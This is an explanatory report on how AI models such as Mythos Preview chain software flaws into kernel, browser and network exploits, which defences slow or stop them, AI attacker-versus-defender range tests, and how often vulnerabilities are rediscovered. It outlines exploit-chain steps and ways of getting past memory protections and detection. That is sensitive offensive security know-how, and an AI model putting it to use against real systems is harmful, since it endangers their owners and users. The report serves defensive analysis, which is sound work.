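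In one of these chains, the model used the first flaw to find where the kernel's contents were in memory and the second to read an important record there. It used the third to write to memory that the kernel had already freed, having arranged for something useful to be in that place when the write landed.

Most of the flaws were unpatched or only just patched in April 2026, so Anthropic withheld the details and instead published digital fingerprints of some of the reports. These will let readers check later that the reports existed at the time, but not that they are correct.

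Carlini and colleagues described one two-flaw chain in full, because patches for both flaws had been available for over a year. The first flaw let a program read a single byte of memory that it should not see. The model found a way to repeat this read at addresses of its choice, and worked around a protection that blocked it from reading the most useful records. It collected what it needed to know about the kernel's layout one byte at a time. It then used the second flaw to make the kernel carry out an instruction that gave the model full privileges.

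The whole job took under a day and cost under $2,000. A comparable exploit that needed only one flaw took half a day and cost under $1,000. The second link roughly doubled the cost, as the arithmetic predicts for links that the model can test and keep. If links multiplied the cost, the job should have been many times as expensive. Two exploits are very little evidence, though, and both costs are upper limits. Both exploits also needed a network administration privilege that most well-protected machines do not give to ordinary users.

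Linux is not a special case. Anthropic has since reported eight complete chains for Windows, which Mythos Preview built from published patches.

### Chains through the browser

Browsers are harder to exploit than kernels in some ways, because they generate code as they run and their memory layout keeps changing. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview nevertheless chained four flaws in one browser to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In several browsers, the model by itself found and combined flaws that allow reading and writing memory. Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make the exploits more serious. One result was a web page that let an attacker write directly to the kernel of any visitor's computer. It is unclear from the published account how much the researchers contributed to that last step.

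In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five more attacks by an unreleased model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) explains the role of each link in the longest of them, which took over a Mac from a single visit to a web page in Chrome:

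1. The first flaw corrupted memory inside Chrome's JavaScript engine.
2. The second got out of the engine's own sandbox and took control of the part of Chrome that displays the page.
3. The third read memory belonging to a more privileged part of the browser and revealed its layout.
4. The fourth used that layout to run code outside the browser's sandbox.

Anthropic calls all five attacks chains, but The Hacker News lists only one public vulnerability record each for the Windows and Linux attacks, so those two may each exploit a single flaw in several steps. Even so, the Linux attack gains full control of a server remotely and without a login, which Mythos Preview had failed to do in April. It works only on servers with a particular network feature switched on.

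Google's release notes confirm part of this by crediting an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude" with some of the Chrome fixes, and Anthropic says all the flaws have patches. Outsiders cannot confirm who joined the flaws into a chain. Anthropic says the work took initial prompting and little human involvement, but has not broken down what people did at each step.

The security company XBOW produced a similar result the same month without special access to an unreleased model. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that XBOW used a public OpenAI model to help build a three-flaw Chrome chain in six days. The chain ran code on Windows, and Google has fixed all three flaws. Google's team had needed about eleven weeks to exploit the two flaws in its Pixel chain. The targets and teams were different, so the ratio between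 the two times means little, but six days is short for a full browser chain.

### Where earlier models stopped

Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview and other leading models on more than fifty of its own code repositories, which helps show whether the models differed in joining bugs or only in finding them. The other models found many of the same bugs, but they would typically identify an interesting one, write a thoughtful account of why it mattered, and then stop. Mythos Preview went on to combine several bugs and prove that the combination worked. Some of these were low-severity bugs of the kind that usually sit unnoticed in a backlog.

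If the other models already had many of the pieces, better searching cannot explain the whole difference. But Cloudflare doesn't give the number of chains, their links or any severity ratings. It also uses "chain" loosely. In its example, an attacker turns a single bug into the ability to read and write memory and then into control of the system, which is only one link by the definition used here. Cloudflare's account therefore supports the claim that the model got better at finishing exploits, but it is weaker evidence about how many separate flaws the model can join.

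Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that another early tester, the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual five to ten a month. Its researchers said the models were getting better at linking seemingly low-severity flaws into workable chains, but they did not say how many chains either.

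Before Mythos Preview, a person usually had to join the weaknesses into a chain. In March, Anthropic described Opus 4.6's Firefox exploit, which worked only with the sandbox removed, as one necessary component of a full attack. In April, a researcher used a Claude Opus model to help build a complete exploit chain against an outdated copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* reports that this took heavy guidance and repeated corrections.

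People have remained involved in the process since then. The security company Quarkslab built a system of AI agents and tried it on FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Lair (2026) reports in *From AI Agents to RCE* that the system found flaws an attacker could chain to run code on someone else's machine, with a human researcher guiding the work and checking the findings. Lair thinks the system around the model matters more than the model. Cloudflare's comparison suggests the opposite, since its models all ran inside the same system. Both could be right if a good system helps a weaker model join flaws together and a stronger model needs less of that help.

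Academic research does not settle the matter, because studies often use assessment methods that cannot be compared, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers published up to March 2026. Almost all of the chains described here are also in well-known software that thousands of people have studied. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, from Schneier on Security, argues that the model is probably weakest on specialised systems such as industrial controls and medical devices, though an attacker who knows such a system well could supply the knowledge the model lacks.

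Some evidence also comes from live systems that nobody had prepared as targets. ANI's *OpenAI, Hugging Face Boost Security After AI Exploit* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI model chained flaws across two companies' systems during an internal test. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that criminals and state groups are also using AI agents, but the intrusions Google describes are attacks on networks rather than software chains.

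### How long the chains are, and how minor the links

No published work shows an AI agent chaining dozens of trivial bugs. The longest AI-built chains with a published count contain four flaws. People have built longer ones, including the 2012 Chrome contest entry, which used roughly ten.

| Chain | Who built it | Flaws | What is known about the flaws taken singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome contest entry, 2012 | A person | About 10 | Little |
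| Pinkie Pie's Chrome chain, 2012 | A person | 6 | One was a missing confirmation prompt |
| Operation Triangulation | People | 4 | One opened all of the phone's physical memory |
| Pixel 9 | People | 2 | Android first rated both Moderate |
| OpenBSD crash | Mythos Preview | 2 | Neither did any harm without the other |
| Linux kernel | Mythos Preview | 2 to 4 | In the published examples, some only read memory |
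| Unnamed browser, April 2026 | Mythos Preview, perhaps with human help | 4 | Nothing |
| Chrome, October 2026 | Unreleased Anthropic model | 4 | Probably all critical or high |
| Chrome, October 2026 | XBOW with a public OpenAI model | 3 | Little |

Larger numbers in the press are usually counts of something other than vulnerabilities. Airbus Protect (2026), for example, describes AISI's simulation The Last Ones as a 32-step attack chain, but those are steps across a network.

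How many of the links were minor depends on what "minor" means. If it means a low or moderate rating, the only chain in the table known to consist entirely of minor weaknesses is the Pixel one, and people built it. The Hacker News reports that 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic sent to Google have since been fixed, all of them rated critical or high. If the four links of the October chain were among them, as seems likely, none was minor in this sense.

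If "minor" instead means that a flaw does little harm alone, both OpenBSD flaws qualify, as do the Linux flaws that only read memory. The third Chrome flaw arguably does too, since it only revealed a memory layout, though it was probably rated at least high. So there is good evidence that AI can build serious attacks from flaws that do little harm alone. The evidence that it can do so from flaws that defenders had rated low comes mainly from Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, and neither has published an example that others could check.

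More persistence will not necessarily lead to longer chains, because an attacker has no reason to add a link unless a barrier requires it. On FreeBSD, Mythos Preview took full control of a server over the network with a single flaw, because the system did not randomise its kernel's memory layout and another common protection did not cover the faulty code. The attack also needed two facts about the server. Anyone could request both through an ordinary feature, which served as a link in the chain even though nobody would count it as a vulnerability.

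Longer chains are also less reliable. An attacker can build the links one at a time, but they all have to work in sequence when the victim opens the page. Cheng and colleagues note that the attacker may get only one attempt. If each link works 95% of the time, a four-link chain works 81% of the time and a ten-link chain only 60%.

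## Defences that slow an attacker and defences that stop one

Attackers add vulnerabilities to a chain only when a protection forces them to, so the value of persistence depends on which protections repeated attempts can overcome. Carlini and colleagues distinguish friction, which makes an attack slow or tedious, from hard barriers, which block an attack however long the attacker tries, unless the attacker finds another flaw. They expect hard barriers to remain important but friction to lose much of its value, because language models "grind through these tedious steps quickly".

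Some defences only add friction, which means they make an attack slower and more tedious. An attacker who can automate many attempts in parallel will soon get through them. A hard barrier, such as a login that requires a cryptographic key, won't give way to repeated attempts, although an automated search might find a copy of the key that someone left exposed.

Suppose a protection adds 1,000 hours of tedious work to an attack. An attacker who pays experts $100 an hour would have to spend another $100,000, and many attackers would give up. An attacker using an agent that does the same work for $1 an hour would spend only another $1,000. Cheaper attempts don't help against a hard barrier that cuts the chance of success to zero.

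Differences between versions of a program can slow an attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that recompiling the Linux kernel with different settings would probably break the details of their published exploits. A human expert would have to redo part of the work for each version, but an agent could presumably do it overnight. Their argument is a prediction, since they did not run the same attacks with and without the protections that make attacks tedious to measure how much each one slowed the model.

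### Is address randomisation a hard barrier?

Carlini and colleagues give two examples of hard barriers, address randomisation and a rule that no piece of memory may be both writable and executable. The rule stops attackers from writing their own code into memory and running it.

Kernel address randomisation seems to slow an attacker rather than stop one. Large parts of the kernel move together, so one leaked address can reveal where everything in that part is. Mythos Preview obtained such addresses both from separate flaws that allowed it to read memory and from the kernel, which exposes one by design. Google's Pixel team estimated that working randomisation would have added about six weeks to its project.

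Randomisation does behave like a hard barrier against guessing, though. Suppose the kernel could be in any of 500 positions and a wrong guess crashes the machine. Guessing on their own copy doesn't help the attacker, because the victim's machine has a different layout. They have to guess on the victim's machine, where each guess has a one in 500 chance of being right. If each crash has an even chance of alerting somebody who ends the attack, the attacker's chance of success is about 0.4%, by the formula for watched networks.

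A persistent attacker does better to look for a leak than to guess a secret value. They can search in private on a copy of the software, and a leak that works there will often work on every machine running the same version. On FreeBSD, Mythos Preview needed a number with about four billion possible values. It could in principle have tried them all, but it found a request to the server whose response left only a few values to try.

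The rule about writable memory has a similar limit. Attackers cannot run their own code from protected memory, however many times they try, but they can still rearrange code that is already there, as Mythos Preview did on FreeBSD. Both protections count as hard barriers only because the definition ends with "unless they find a further flaw". Friction slows attackers down, while a hard barrier forces them to find another flaw or another route. If automated search makes flaws easier to find, hard barriers will also become easier to pass.

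### Where protections held

In the largest published failure, Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found many flaws that let an attacker write outside the permitted memory. An attacker could trigger many of them over the network, but the model could not turn any into a working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered protections. The model did build exploit chains for attackers who already had an account on the machine. A plausible reason for the difference is that a program on the machine can make many requests to the kernel and adjust to the responses, while a remote attacker sees much less.

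If 3,000 scans were independent attempts, zero successes would suggest a true success rate below about one in 1,000. But runs of one model tend to fail for the same reasons, so they aren't fully independent. A scan is also mostly a search for flaws, so there were probably far fewer serious attempts to build an exploit. The unreleased Anthropic model that later took over some Linux servers remotely may have succeeded because it was better or because it found a more useful flaw.

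The other failure concerns the virtual machine monitor, which Mythos Preview could crash but not take over. Its programmers had used a memory-safe language, which prevents most memory errors by checking how a program uses memory. Such languages let programmers switch off some checks where necessary, as they must in a virtual machine monitor because it deals directly with hardware. The flaw was in one of these unchecked operations and let a customer's virtual machine write into the shared computer's memory. Carlini and colleagues therefore think an attacker could conceivably use it as part of a chain. The failure is weak evidence that the protections would hold against a longer attempt, since it involves one flaw and one model, and Carlini and colleagues do not report how long the model tried.

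ExploitGym provides broader evidence. Standard protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits in that test, but several protections were switched on at once, so the result cannot show which of them were responsible.

### Sandboxes and memory tagging

A sandbox is the kind of defence that stops an attacker, since an attacker inside it usually needs another flaw to get out. Retrying helps only if it turns up that flaw. Defenders gain most when they remove a whole escape route. Mozilla did this in Firefox, and AI models later tried that route many times and failed. Fixing one escape at a time lets a persistent attacker look for the next, and the browser chains that Anthropic and XBOW reported show that there have been more to find.

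Cloudflare recommends applying the same idea within an organisation's own software, so that a flaw in one part gives no access to the others. It also recommends placing defences in front of an application to keep attackers from reaching the flaw. Neither measure requires the defender to know about a flaw in advance, which helps when attackers can find new ones quickly. Cloudflare sells products built on these principles, and its report gives no measurements of how well they stop AI agents.

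Memory tagging adds protection in the hardware. The chip gives each block of memory a tag and gives legitimate references to that block the same tag. If a program uses a reference with the wrong tag, the chip stops it. ARM's version has only 16 possible tags, so a reference with a random tag would pass the check about one time in 16. Repeated guessing is still risky for an attacker in the kernel, because a failed guess usually crashes the machine and would probably reveal the attack.

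Apple spent five years developing Memory Integrity Enforcement, a system based on ARM's, and introduced it with its M5 and A19 chips. According to the security company Calif, Apple's research found that the system disrupts every public exploit chain against modern versions of iOS, including the Coruna kit. In May 2026 Calif reported an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of an M5 Mac with the protection on. The exploit uses two vulnerabilities that a researcher found on 25 April with help from Mythos Preview, and the team had it working by 1 May.

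Comparing six days with five years is slightly unfair, because Apple had to block as many attacks as possible, while Calif needed only one that worked. The six days also leave out the time Calif spent studying how AI could help get past memory tagging before it found these flaws. Calif's attack starts from an account on the Mac, so an outsider would need at least one more step to get that far.

Calif also says that the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but that human experts were important in getting past the new protection. It does not report the cost or the number of attempts. The result is good evidence that AI helps experts defeat even the newest hardware protections, but much weaker evidence that a model could do it alone by trying for long enough. Calif says that nobody meant the system to be unbreakable, and that as AI finds more flaws, some will inevitably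 be powerful enough to get past it.

### Removing the flaws themselves

If the strength of a hard barrier depends on the rarity of the flaws needed to break it, making flaws rarer strengthens every such barrier at once. The best measurements of this come from Android, whose developers now write much of their new code in Rust, a memory-safe language, instead of C or C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time. They had made up more than 70% in 2019.

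Memory flaws could make up a smaller share of vulnerabilities just because other kinds of flaw had become more common, so the number of flaws per line is more informative. Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of close to 1,000 per million for its C and C++.

One flaw is very little to base a rate on. It is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines, which is still roughly 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. About 4% of the Rust code uses operations that the language does not fully check. If all of the risk were in that 4%, its rate would be about five per million lines. The larger uncertainty is how many flaws nobody has found yet. People have searched C and C++ code for decades, and Google published these figures before Mythos Preview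 found its flaw in the virtual machine monitor.

The one Rust flaw never reached a public release, and another protection would have made it harmless on many phones. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, puts forbidden zones around large blocks. A program that overran its block because of this flaw would hit a forbidden zone and crash. Vander Stoep describes this protection as deterministic, meaning it works the same way every time. It comes closer to a hard barrier than randomisation because there is no secret to guess or leak. However, it is not mandatory on Android, and Google still gave the flaw a public vulnerability number.

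Vander Stoep argues that a high density of flaws undermines otherwise solid designs because attackers can chain the flaws to get past each defence. Suppose a system has four barriers, with an average of three flaws per barrier, any one of which is enough to break it. If flaws occur at random, each barrier has about a 95% chance of being breakable, and there is an 81% chance that all four are. If memory-safe languages cut the number of flaws a hundredfold, those chances fall to 3% and less than one in a million.

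Real systems won't improve that much soon, because most of them contain a lot of old code and Google's approach is mainly to use Rust for new code. Rust is at least an easy choice for developers writing new code. Google has to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and Rust code reviews take about 25% less time.

Memory-safe languages also don't prevent most logic flaws. Mythos Preview found several that let a stranger become an administrator of a web application, and others that let someone log in without a password or a second security code. As memory errors become rarer, attackers will presumably use more of these flaws.

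### Segmented networks and lockouts

Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that a US federal guide for industrial systems treats it as a primary defence. The guide recommends enforcing segmentation as a policy that can change with the network, rather than fixing it at the design stage. It also recommends isolating particularly important equipment, for example by separating control systems from safety systems.

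This advice matters because intruders often cross between segments without exploiting any software vulnerability. In one of the tests described below, an AI agent crossed a company network of seven segments this way, relying on default passwords, reused passwords and the network's own administrative tools. More attempts weaken segmentation because they make an attacker more likely to find a gap that someone has left between segments. AISI's simulated networks show the same thing on a larger scale. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience.

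Lockouts and rate limits only slow an attacker down, but the defender controls the delay, and a faster machine can't shorten it. A machine making 1,000 guesses a second would try all one million possible six-digit codes in 17 minutes. If the system accepts one guess a minute, finding the right code takes almost a year on average. If it locks the account after ten wrong guesses, the attacker has a one in 100,000 chance of finding the code, however persistent they are.

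A lockout fails if the attacker can copy the protected data and guess on their own computer, where the lockout doesn't apply. It is also weaker against an attacker who will accept any account. Ten guesses at each of 10,000 accounts give them a nearly 10% chance of opening at least one.

### When each failure can expose the attacker

Whether an attacker can practise on a copy matters for other protections too. A company's passwords, machine layouts and network settings exist only on its own systems, so the attacker has to test them there, where somebody may be watching.

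The formula for watched networks covers a single step, but an intruder usually has to complete several. Suppose there are three steps, each attempt at a step works 10% of the time, and each failure has a 5% chance of exposing the intruder. The intruder completes one step before discovery 69% of the time and all three 33% of the time. If better monitoring raises the chance of exposure to 20% per failure, the intruder completes all three less than 5% of the time. Quadrupling the chance of exposure per failure reduces successful attacks about sevenfold because the intruder has to complete every step undetected.

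In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI staff set several models to work on a test copy of the institute's own research platform, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step route to other users' work and data, which cost less than £150 in model fees. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI has since fixed the problem.

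The test copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system detected nothing. A more advanced one flagged some of the agents' behaviour, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other identities. Persistence made those attempts easier to detect, because an agent that needed only one would have left no repetition to flag. AISI does not say how many attempts went undetected, or whether staff could have stepped in before the agent reached the data.

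An attacker can also use persistence against defences on individual machines. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), AI agents sometimes got past these defences by varying what they sent. An attacker who can buy the same security product can test the variations on their own copy and send the target only the one that works.

### Tests with active defenders

The most direct evidence on detection comes from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same AI attacker on simulated networks with and without an AI defender. Both used Opus 4.6, except where the table lists a different model for the defender. The attacker tried to collect planted files called flags on the networks of six and 30 machines, and to take control of machines on the company network and in the two linked organisations.

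| Network | Defence | What the attacker took | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags | Under 30 minutes |
| 6 machines | One machine defended | 4 of 6 flags | 1-hour limit |
| 6 machines | Every machine defended | Nothing | 1-hour limit |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags | 22 minutes |
| 30 machines | One machine defended | 18 to 21 flags | 1-hour limit |
| 30 machines | Every machine defended | Nothing | 1-hour limit |
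| Company network | None | 11 of 13 machines | 4 hours 11 minutes |
| Company network | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines | 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Company network | Smaller model | 11 of 13 machines | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| Two linked organisations | None | 16 machines | About 48 hours over several runs |
| Two linked organisations | Opus 4.6 | Nothing | 6 hours 53 minutes |
| Two linked organisations | Smaller model | Nothing | 4 hours 39 minutes |

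Defending one machine helped little, because the attacker usually found an equivalent one next to it. Defending every machine stopped the attacker completely, but on the 30-machine network the defenders did this by blocking so much traffic that nobody could reach any of the servers. A real company could not do business that way, so the result on that network overstates what a defender could achieve while keeping the network in use.

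The two-organisation network shows detection at work more clearly. The attacker set off 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes, and 16 minutes later the defender had blocked its address throughout the outer part of the network. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in and failed. However, it had also been slow in some earlier runs without a defender, taking only three machines in four hours in one run and three in ten hours in another. The smaller defending model put many of its protections in the wrong place, but the attacker still got nothing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute that mainly to existing protections, such as strong passwords.

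On the company network, the Opus defender detected 6,192 attempts to guess passwords and blocked the attacker's address. The attacker still won because the defender had changed the users' passwords but overlooked the default ones on the monitoring equipment. As expected when attackers chain vulnerabilities, one overlooked weakness was enough to get past the other defences.

All of these results come from very few runs. On the company network and the two linked organisations, the defender also had a 30-minute head start, full knowledge of the network and no ordinary users generating false alarms. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES, which have a commercial interest in such tools and simulations.

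Still, friction can remain useful against attacks on live systems. On the company network, the defender failed to stop the attacker but made the attack take almost three times as long, 12 hours and nine minutes instead of four hours and 11 minutes. The extra eight hours would cost an AI attacker little in model fees, but they would give a security team more time to notice the intruder. If the team has a 10% chance of doing so in any given hour, the attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed falls from 64% to 28%.

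## How often two parties find the same flaw

A chain works only while all its flaws remain unfixed, so an attacker who has built one depends on nobody else finding and reporting any of them. Rediscovery is when two or more parties independently find the same vulnerability. If it is common, an attacker's stock of flaws goes out of date quickly, and a defender gains little by keeping a flaw secret while preparing a fix, because an attacker may soon find it too.

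Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) points out that OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher. A count of rediscoveries based on those records would miss one of the best-known cases.

Before AI, most interest in this question came from an argument about governments keeping some flaws secret. Intelligence agencies do this so they can use the flaws for spying, but it leaves their own citizens exposed if someone else finds them. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, complained that governments were deciding which flaws to keep secret with hardly any data on how often others find the same ones.

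### Three counts from before AI

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment examined three years of Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit several people with reporting the same flaw. Of 182 flaws with a credited reporter, he confirmed that 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. The count includes only duplicates reported before the patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw already fixed. Microsoft may also have failed to credit some duplicates, so Ozment thought the count was, if anything, too low.

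For the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on a private group's stock of about 200 zero-day exploits, collected over 14 years, and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the stock. The share was under 1% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

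Herr and colleagues used the largest dataset, drawn from the bug records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%. The rate ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL, where two of 57 flaws had a second finder, to 21.9% for Android. The often-quoted figure of 15–20% a year comes from the July 2017 version of the paper. By October, they had found that many of Chrome's "duplicates" were repeat reports from the same person or from Google's automated fuzzing system, and removing these lowered the overall rate.

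| Study | Flaws | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | A second person reported it before the patch | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | About 200 behind one group's private exploits | Somebody outside the group made it public | 5.7% a year |
| Herr and colleagues, revised | 2,679, nearly all rated high or critical | A second party reported it, usually before the patch | 12.7% |

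### Why the figures differ

The three studies looked at different flaws and different finders. Every flaw in the RAND stock was good enough for specialists to build an exploit on, while the browser records include many flaws that an ordinary fuzzer can find. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build private exploits may look for different flaws and use different methods from people who report what they find.

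Counts of duplicate reports also depend on how long a flaw stays unpatched. If a flaw had a steady 20% chance of rediscovery in a year and its maintainers patched it after 60 days, a count of duplicate reports would give a rate of only 3.6%. The chance was far from steady in Chrome and Android, where Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came within about a month of the first report.

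Ozment offers several reasons why finds might cluster like this. People use the same tools, and when somebody describes a new type of flaw, others look for it in the same popular products. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries. Finders who follow the same news are not entirely independent, and Herr and colleagues say they could not fully correct for this.

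The 5.7% figure also fits poorly with RAND's other results. If exploits that last 6.9 years on average became public at a steady rate, more than 13% would do so in the first year. In fact, a quarter lasted less than about 18 months. Part of the gap may exist because researchers published some of the flaws they held. The yearly figures also varied so much that their median is a poor guide to any one year.

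Both 2017 studies drew criticism. According to CyberScoop's *Study*, Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, objected that the Harvard data mixed up flaws that bounty hunters find with flaws that a hostile government would find. He said that measuring the overlap that mattered would require security clearances from the United States, China and Russia. The original Harvard paper estimated that American agencies might secretly have known about up to a third of the zero-days found in attacks each year. The revised version drops that estimate.

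In a critique on Flashpoint's website, Risk Based Security complained that nobody could check RAND's figures because the data were private. It assembled its own set of Microsoft flaws to show how easily the choice of data changes the result. One flaw in that set had nine credited finders, and one researcher seemed to have sold the same flaw to two bounty programmes, which could be miscounted as rediscovery.

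The one look at a real government stock of flaws came in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. One of five serious flaws in the leak had already turned up in someone else's attacks, a rate of 20%. Herr and colleagues warn against relying on that figure because nobody knows what share of the agency's stock the leak contained.

### Are there too many flaws to exhaust?

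An older dispute concerns whether finding and fixing flaws does any good at all. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued in 2004 that it might not. A researcher who finds a flaw and says nothing does no harm unless an attacker finds it too. One who reports it alerts every attacker, and many users will be slow to install the patch. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, *C*ₛ the damage attackers do while only they know about it, and *C*ₚ the damage they do once it is public. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

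*p* × (*C*ₛ + *C*ₚ) > *C*ₚ

If a flaw does a quarter as much damage while it is secret as it does once it is public, reporting it reduces the expected damage only when the chance that someone else will find it is above 80%.

Rescorla thought the chance of two parties finding the same flaw was tiny. He found no clear decline in the rate at which people discovered flaws in four operating systems, as if the supply were practically endless. If people search such a supply at random, two of them will hardly ever find the same flaw. Thor Lancelot Simon replied on a mailing list that in his experience people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla agreed that nobody had studied the question enough.

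*Milk or Wine* tested the idea in 2006 with better records, from OpenBSD. Ozment and Schechter traced 140 flaws through 7.5 years of changes to its code and found that 87 were already there when the study began. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period but only 28 in the second, so the supply seemed to be running down slowly. Finding half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years, and Ozment and Schechter used a statistical model to estimate that about a third were still there at the end. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the work to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, and found that both programs became more secure with age.

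By the end of the 2006 study, people had reported an average of fewer than seven flaws per million lines of OpenBSD code, compared with Google's historical figure of nearly 1,000 for C and C++. The counting methods differ, but the size of the gap suggests that the OpenBSD figure reflects how hard people had looked as much as how many flaws there were. They also missed the OpenBSD crash that Mythos Preview found in 2026, although the faulty code was there for most of the study.

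Rediscovery can be common even when a program has a huge number of flaws, because some are much easier to find than others. If a program has ten easy flaws and 990 hard ones, a searcher with a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 0.5% chance of finding each hard one will find about five of each. A second searcher with the same abilities will find about half of the first one's easy flaws and almost none of the hard ones, so roughly a quarter of their finds overlap. If all 1,000 flaws were equally hard to find and each searcher still found ten, the overlap would be about 1%. In both cases, the two searchers together miss about 98% of the flaws.

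Rescorla may have been right that the supply of flaws is huge but wrong about how often people find the same ones. For attackers, the flaws worth keeping are those that are hard to find.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

In the spring of 2026, maintainers began to complain that several people were sending them the same AI-found flaws. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, as saying that duplicate reports, which had never happened before, now came in every day. Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026), another kernel developer, wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix.

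Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* also quotes a warning in new kernel documentation that several researchers often find the same bug with AI on the same day. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported duplicate findings from independent groups using language models.

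The only number comes from Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, who wrote that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once. If each of those was reported exactly twice, half of all valid reports would belong to a pair. He added that each invalid report had so far been invalid in a different way. His figure is an impression from one project, and he did not say what period it covered.

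ROI AI (2026), a company that reports AI-found flaws, disagreed, writing that it had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If a third of that project's valid bugs had arrived more than once, the chance of seeing no duplicates among twelve would be less than 1%. But the project may have differed from Samba, or may not have worked through the reports yet. ROI AI also argued that duplicates are useful because they show maintainers which flaws to fix first.

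Some of the increase in duplicate reports would have happened even if AI tools did not tend to find the same flaws. Tarreau said that kernel reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, roughly a twentyfold increase. With 20 times as many reports, there are about 400 times as many pairs that could match. Maintainers' accounts don't show how much of the increase in duplicates came from this effect and how much from a real similarity between the tools.

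### Do different models find the same flaws?

Controlled tests can, because they run different models on the same code. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran 24 configurations twice each, and together they found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best configuration found 60% of them in its two runs. Only 38, or 14%, were the work of a single model, so at least one other model found each of the remaining 86%. (Across a wider set of tests, the single-model share was 28%.)

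The same model often found different flaws when it ran again. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of all the flaws found in two runs appeared in both. An attacker therefore faces little risk that any one other scan will find the same flaw, but more risk when dozens of people scan the same program with different models.

*PROBE* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna nine times over a set of known bugs. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that none of the runs found, and an 87% chance of finding one that all nine found. If models had found the same number of bugs but at random within each category, the chance would have been between 12% and 17%. This is the pattern of easy and hard flaws again, and a maintainer could use repeated runs to judge how soon somebody else is likely to report a flaw.

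People and models find the same flaws less often than two runs of the same model do. *PROBE* measured the share of another Luna run's findings that a typical Luna run recovered, and the share of human findings it recovered. For the median type of bug, the first share was 6.3 times the second. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), security testers with access to a language model made 104 distinct findings, and testers without one made 62. The two groups had 46 findings in common. The unaided group made 16 findings that the other group missed, including ten rated high and one rated critical.

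If someone holds flaws that people found before AI, a rival with a language model may find many of them. An attacker whose own model found a flaw has more reason to worry that a rival will find it too. *QuiLL* (2025) also reported strong overlap between earlier models, with some flaws that nearly all of them recognised and others that none did.

The overlap is highest for familiar mistakes. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), all 25 runs on one web project found the same hard-coded database password and several other standard flaws. Models did worse on less obvious problems such as missing resource limits. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten cheaper models a set of flaws that AI systems had found in real software. The models could rediscover most of the flaws, but no single run found most of them. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, the usual languages of websites.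 Of the 11 that every model missed, nine were in C, the language of the Linux kernel and much other system software.

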